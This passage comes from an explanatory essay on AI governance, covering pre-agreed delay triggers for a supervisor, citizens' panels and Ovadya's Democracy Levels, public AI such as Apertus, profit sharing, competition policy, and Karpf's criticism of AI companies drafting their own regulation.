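Naming one person could also make that person a scapegoat, or too afraid to let anything useful go ahead. Surgeons, for example, can lower their recorded death rates by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the person by whether they weighed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, even if a reasonable decision turned out badly.

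An outside supervisor may be biased toward ordering too many delays, because it loses nothing from them. Agreeing beforehand on the conditions for a delay reduces this problem. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before mid-afternoon, so nobody has to argue during a panic about whether to halt. The supervisor could similarly stop a model that failed a specified test, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it.

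### Letting citizens decide

Ovadya and colleagues propose handing citizens' panels some decisions that depend more on values than on technical judgment, such as how a chatbot should behave when users ask about politics. The panels are usually chosen by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels measure how much power a company or government has given up.

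| Level | Who decides on rules for AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone |
| L1 | The company, after hearing a panel's recommendations |
| L2 | A panel writes the rules, but the company can amend or veto them by a set procedure |
| L3 | A panel writes binding rules |
| L4 | An agreed event, such as the deployment of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

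Anthropic's 2023 experiment with rules from the public was roughly at L1, and the company later adopted one of those rules for a model it deployed. A French climate assembly shows why the level matters. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he later rejected some and weakened others, and the assembly's 150 members had no power to stop him.

A binding process can also commit a company to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to a higher level if participants are poorly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. Citizens' panels are too slow to judge within a week whether a particular model is safe, but they could decide in advance how much risk would justify a delay.

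### Public AI, profit sharing and competition

A publicly owned developer would have no shareholders to satisfy. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are open to anyone. Apertus was well behind the frontier, and catching up would be expensive, since Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in a single quarter. Public AI can still give schools and government offices an alternative to private suppliers and give researchers a model they can examine fully, but it would do little to slow the leading companies. A government could also misuse a model it owned, so the operator would need independence similar to a public broadcaster's.

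Profit sharing would distribute the gains from AI without necessarily changing how companies pursue them. A 25% tax on company A's profits would reduce its earnings from $8 billion to $6 billion if it released alone and from $6 billion to $4.5 billion if both companies tested, so releasing alone would still earn it more. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such policies could help people who lose their jobs keep their bargaining power. But if citizens' accounts held shares in AI companies, voters would also have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

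Competition policy addresses dominance more directly. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recommends more competition among suppliers of compute, fairer conditions for developers and open channels for selling AI products. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced the telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Later innovation based on those patents rose by about 15% in other industries. AT&T had also held back inventions such as the answering machine because they threatened its business.

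This evidence has mixed implications for safety. Corrigan cites research in which competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it, but people worried about a race may not want faster innovation. A regulator can partly avoid this conflict by opening the markets around frontier AI to competition. For instance, making it easy for a hospital to change suppliers reduces a developer's leverage without creating another frontier developer.

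### Who should choose the remedy?

Karpf objects to letting the heads of AI companies design any of these rules, however good their intentions. In September Karpf accused Amodei of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, and of making proposals that Anthropic could revise whenever they became inconvenient. As an alternative, Karpf pointed to Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

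Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company can endanger the public. A law that let the government stop a training run would also bind Anthropic. But Karpf's concern about the details remains strong. The important choices are who licenses the testers, what counts as a large increase in capability, and how quickly a company can appeal, and Anthropic's leaked bill was weak on questions like these.

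Legislators will still need the companies' knowledge, and rejecting every proposal that benefits a company would rule out many good ones. Legislators could judge such proposals better if they had their own experts. Cohen told Stanton that it was important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Congress once had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, but it stopped funding the office in 1995.
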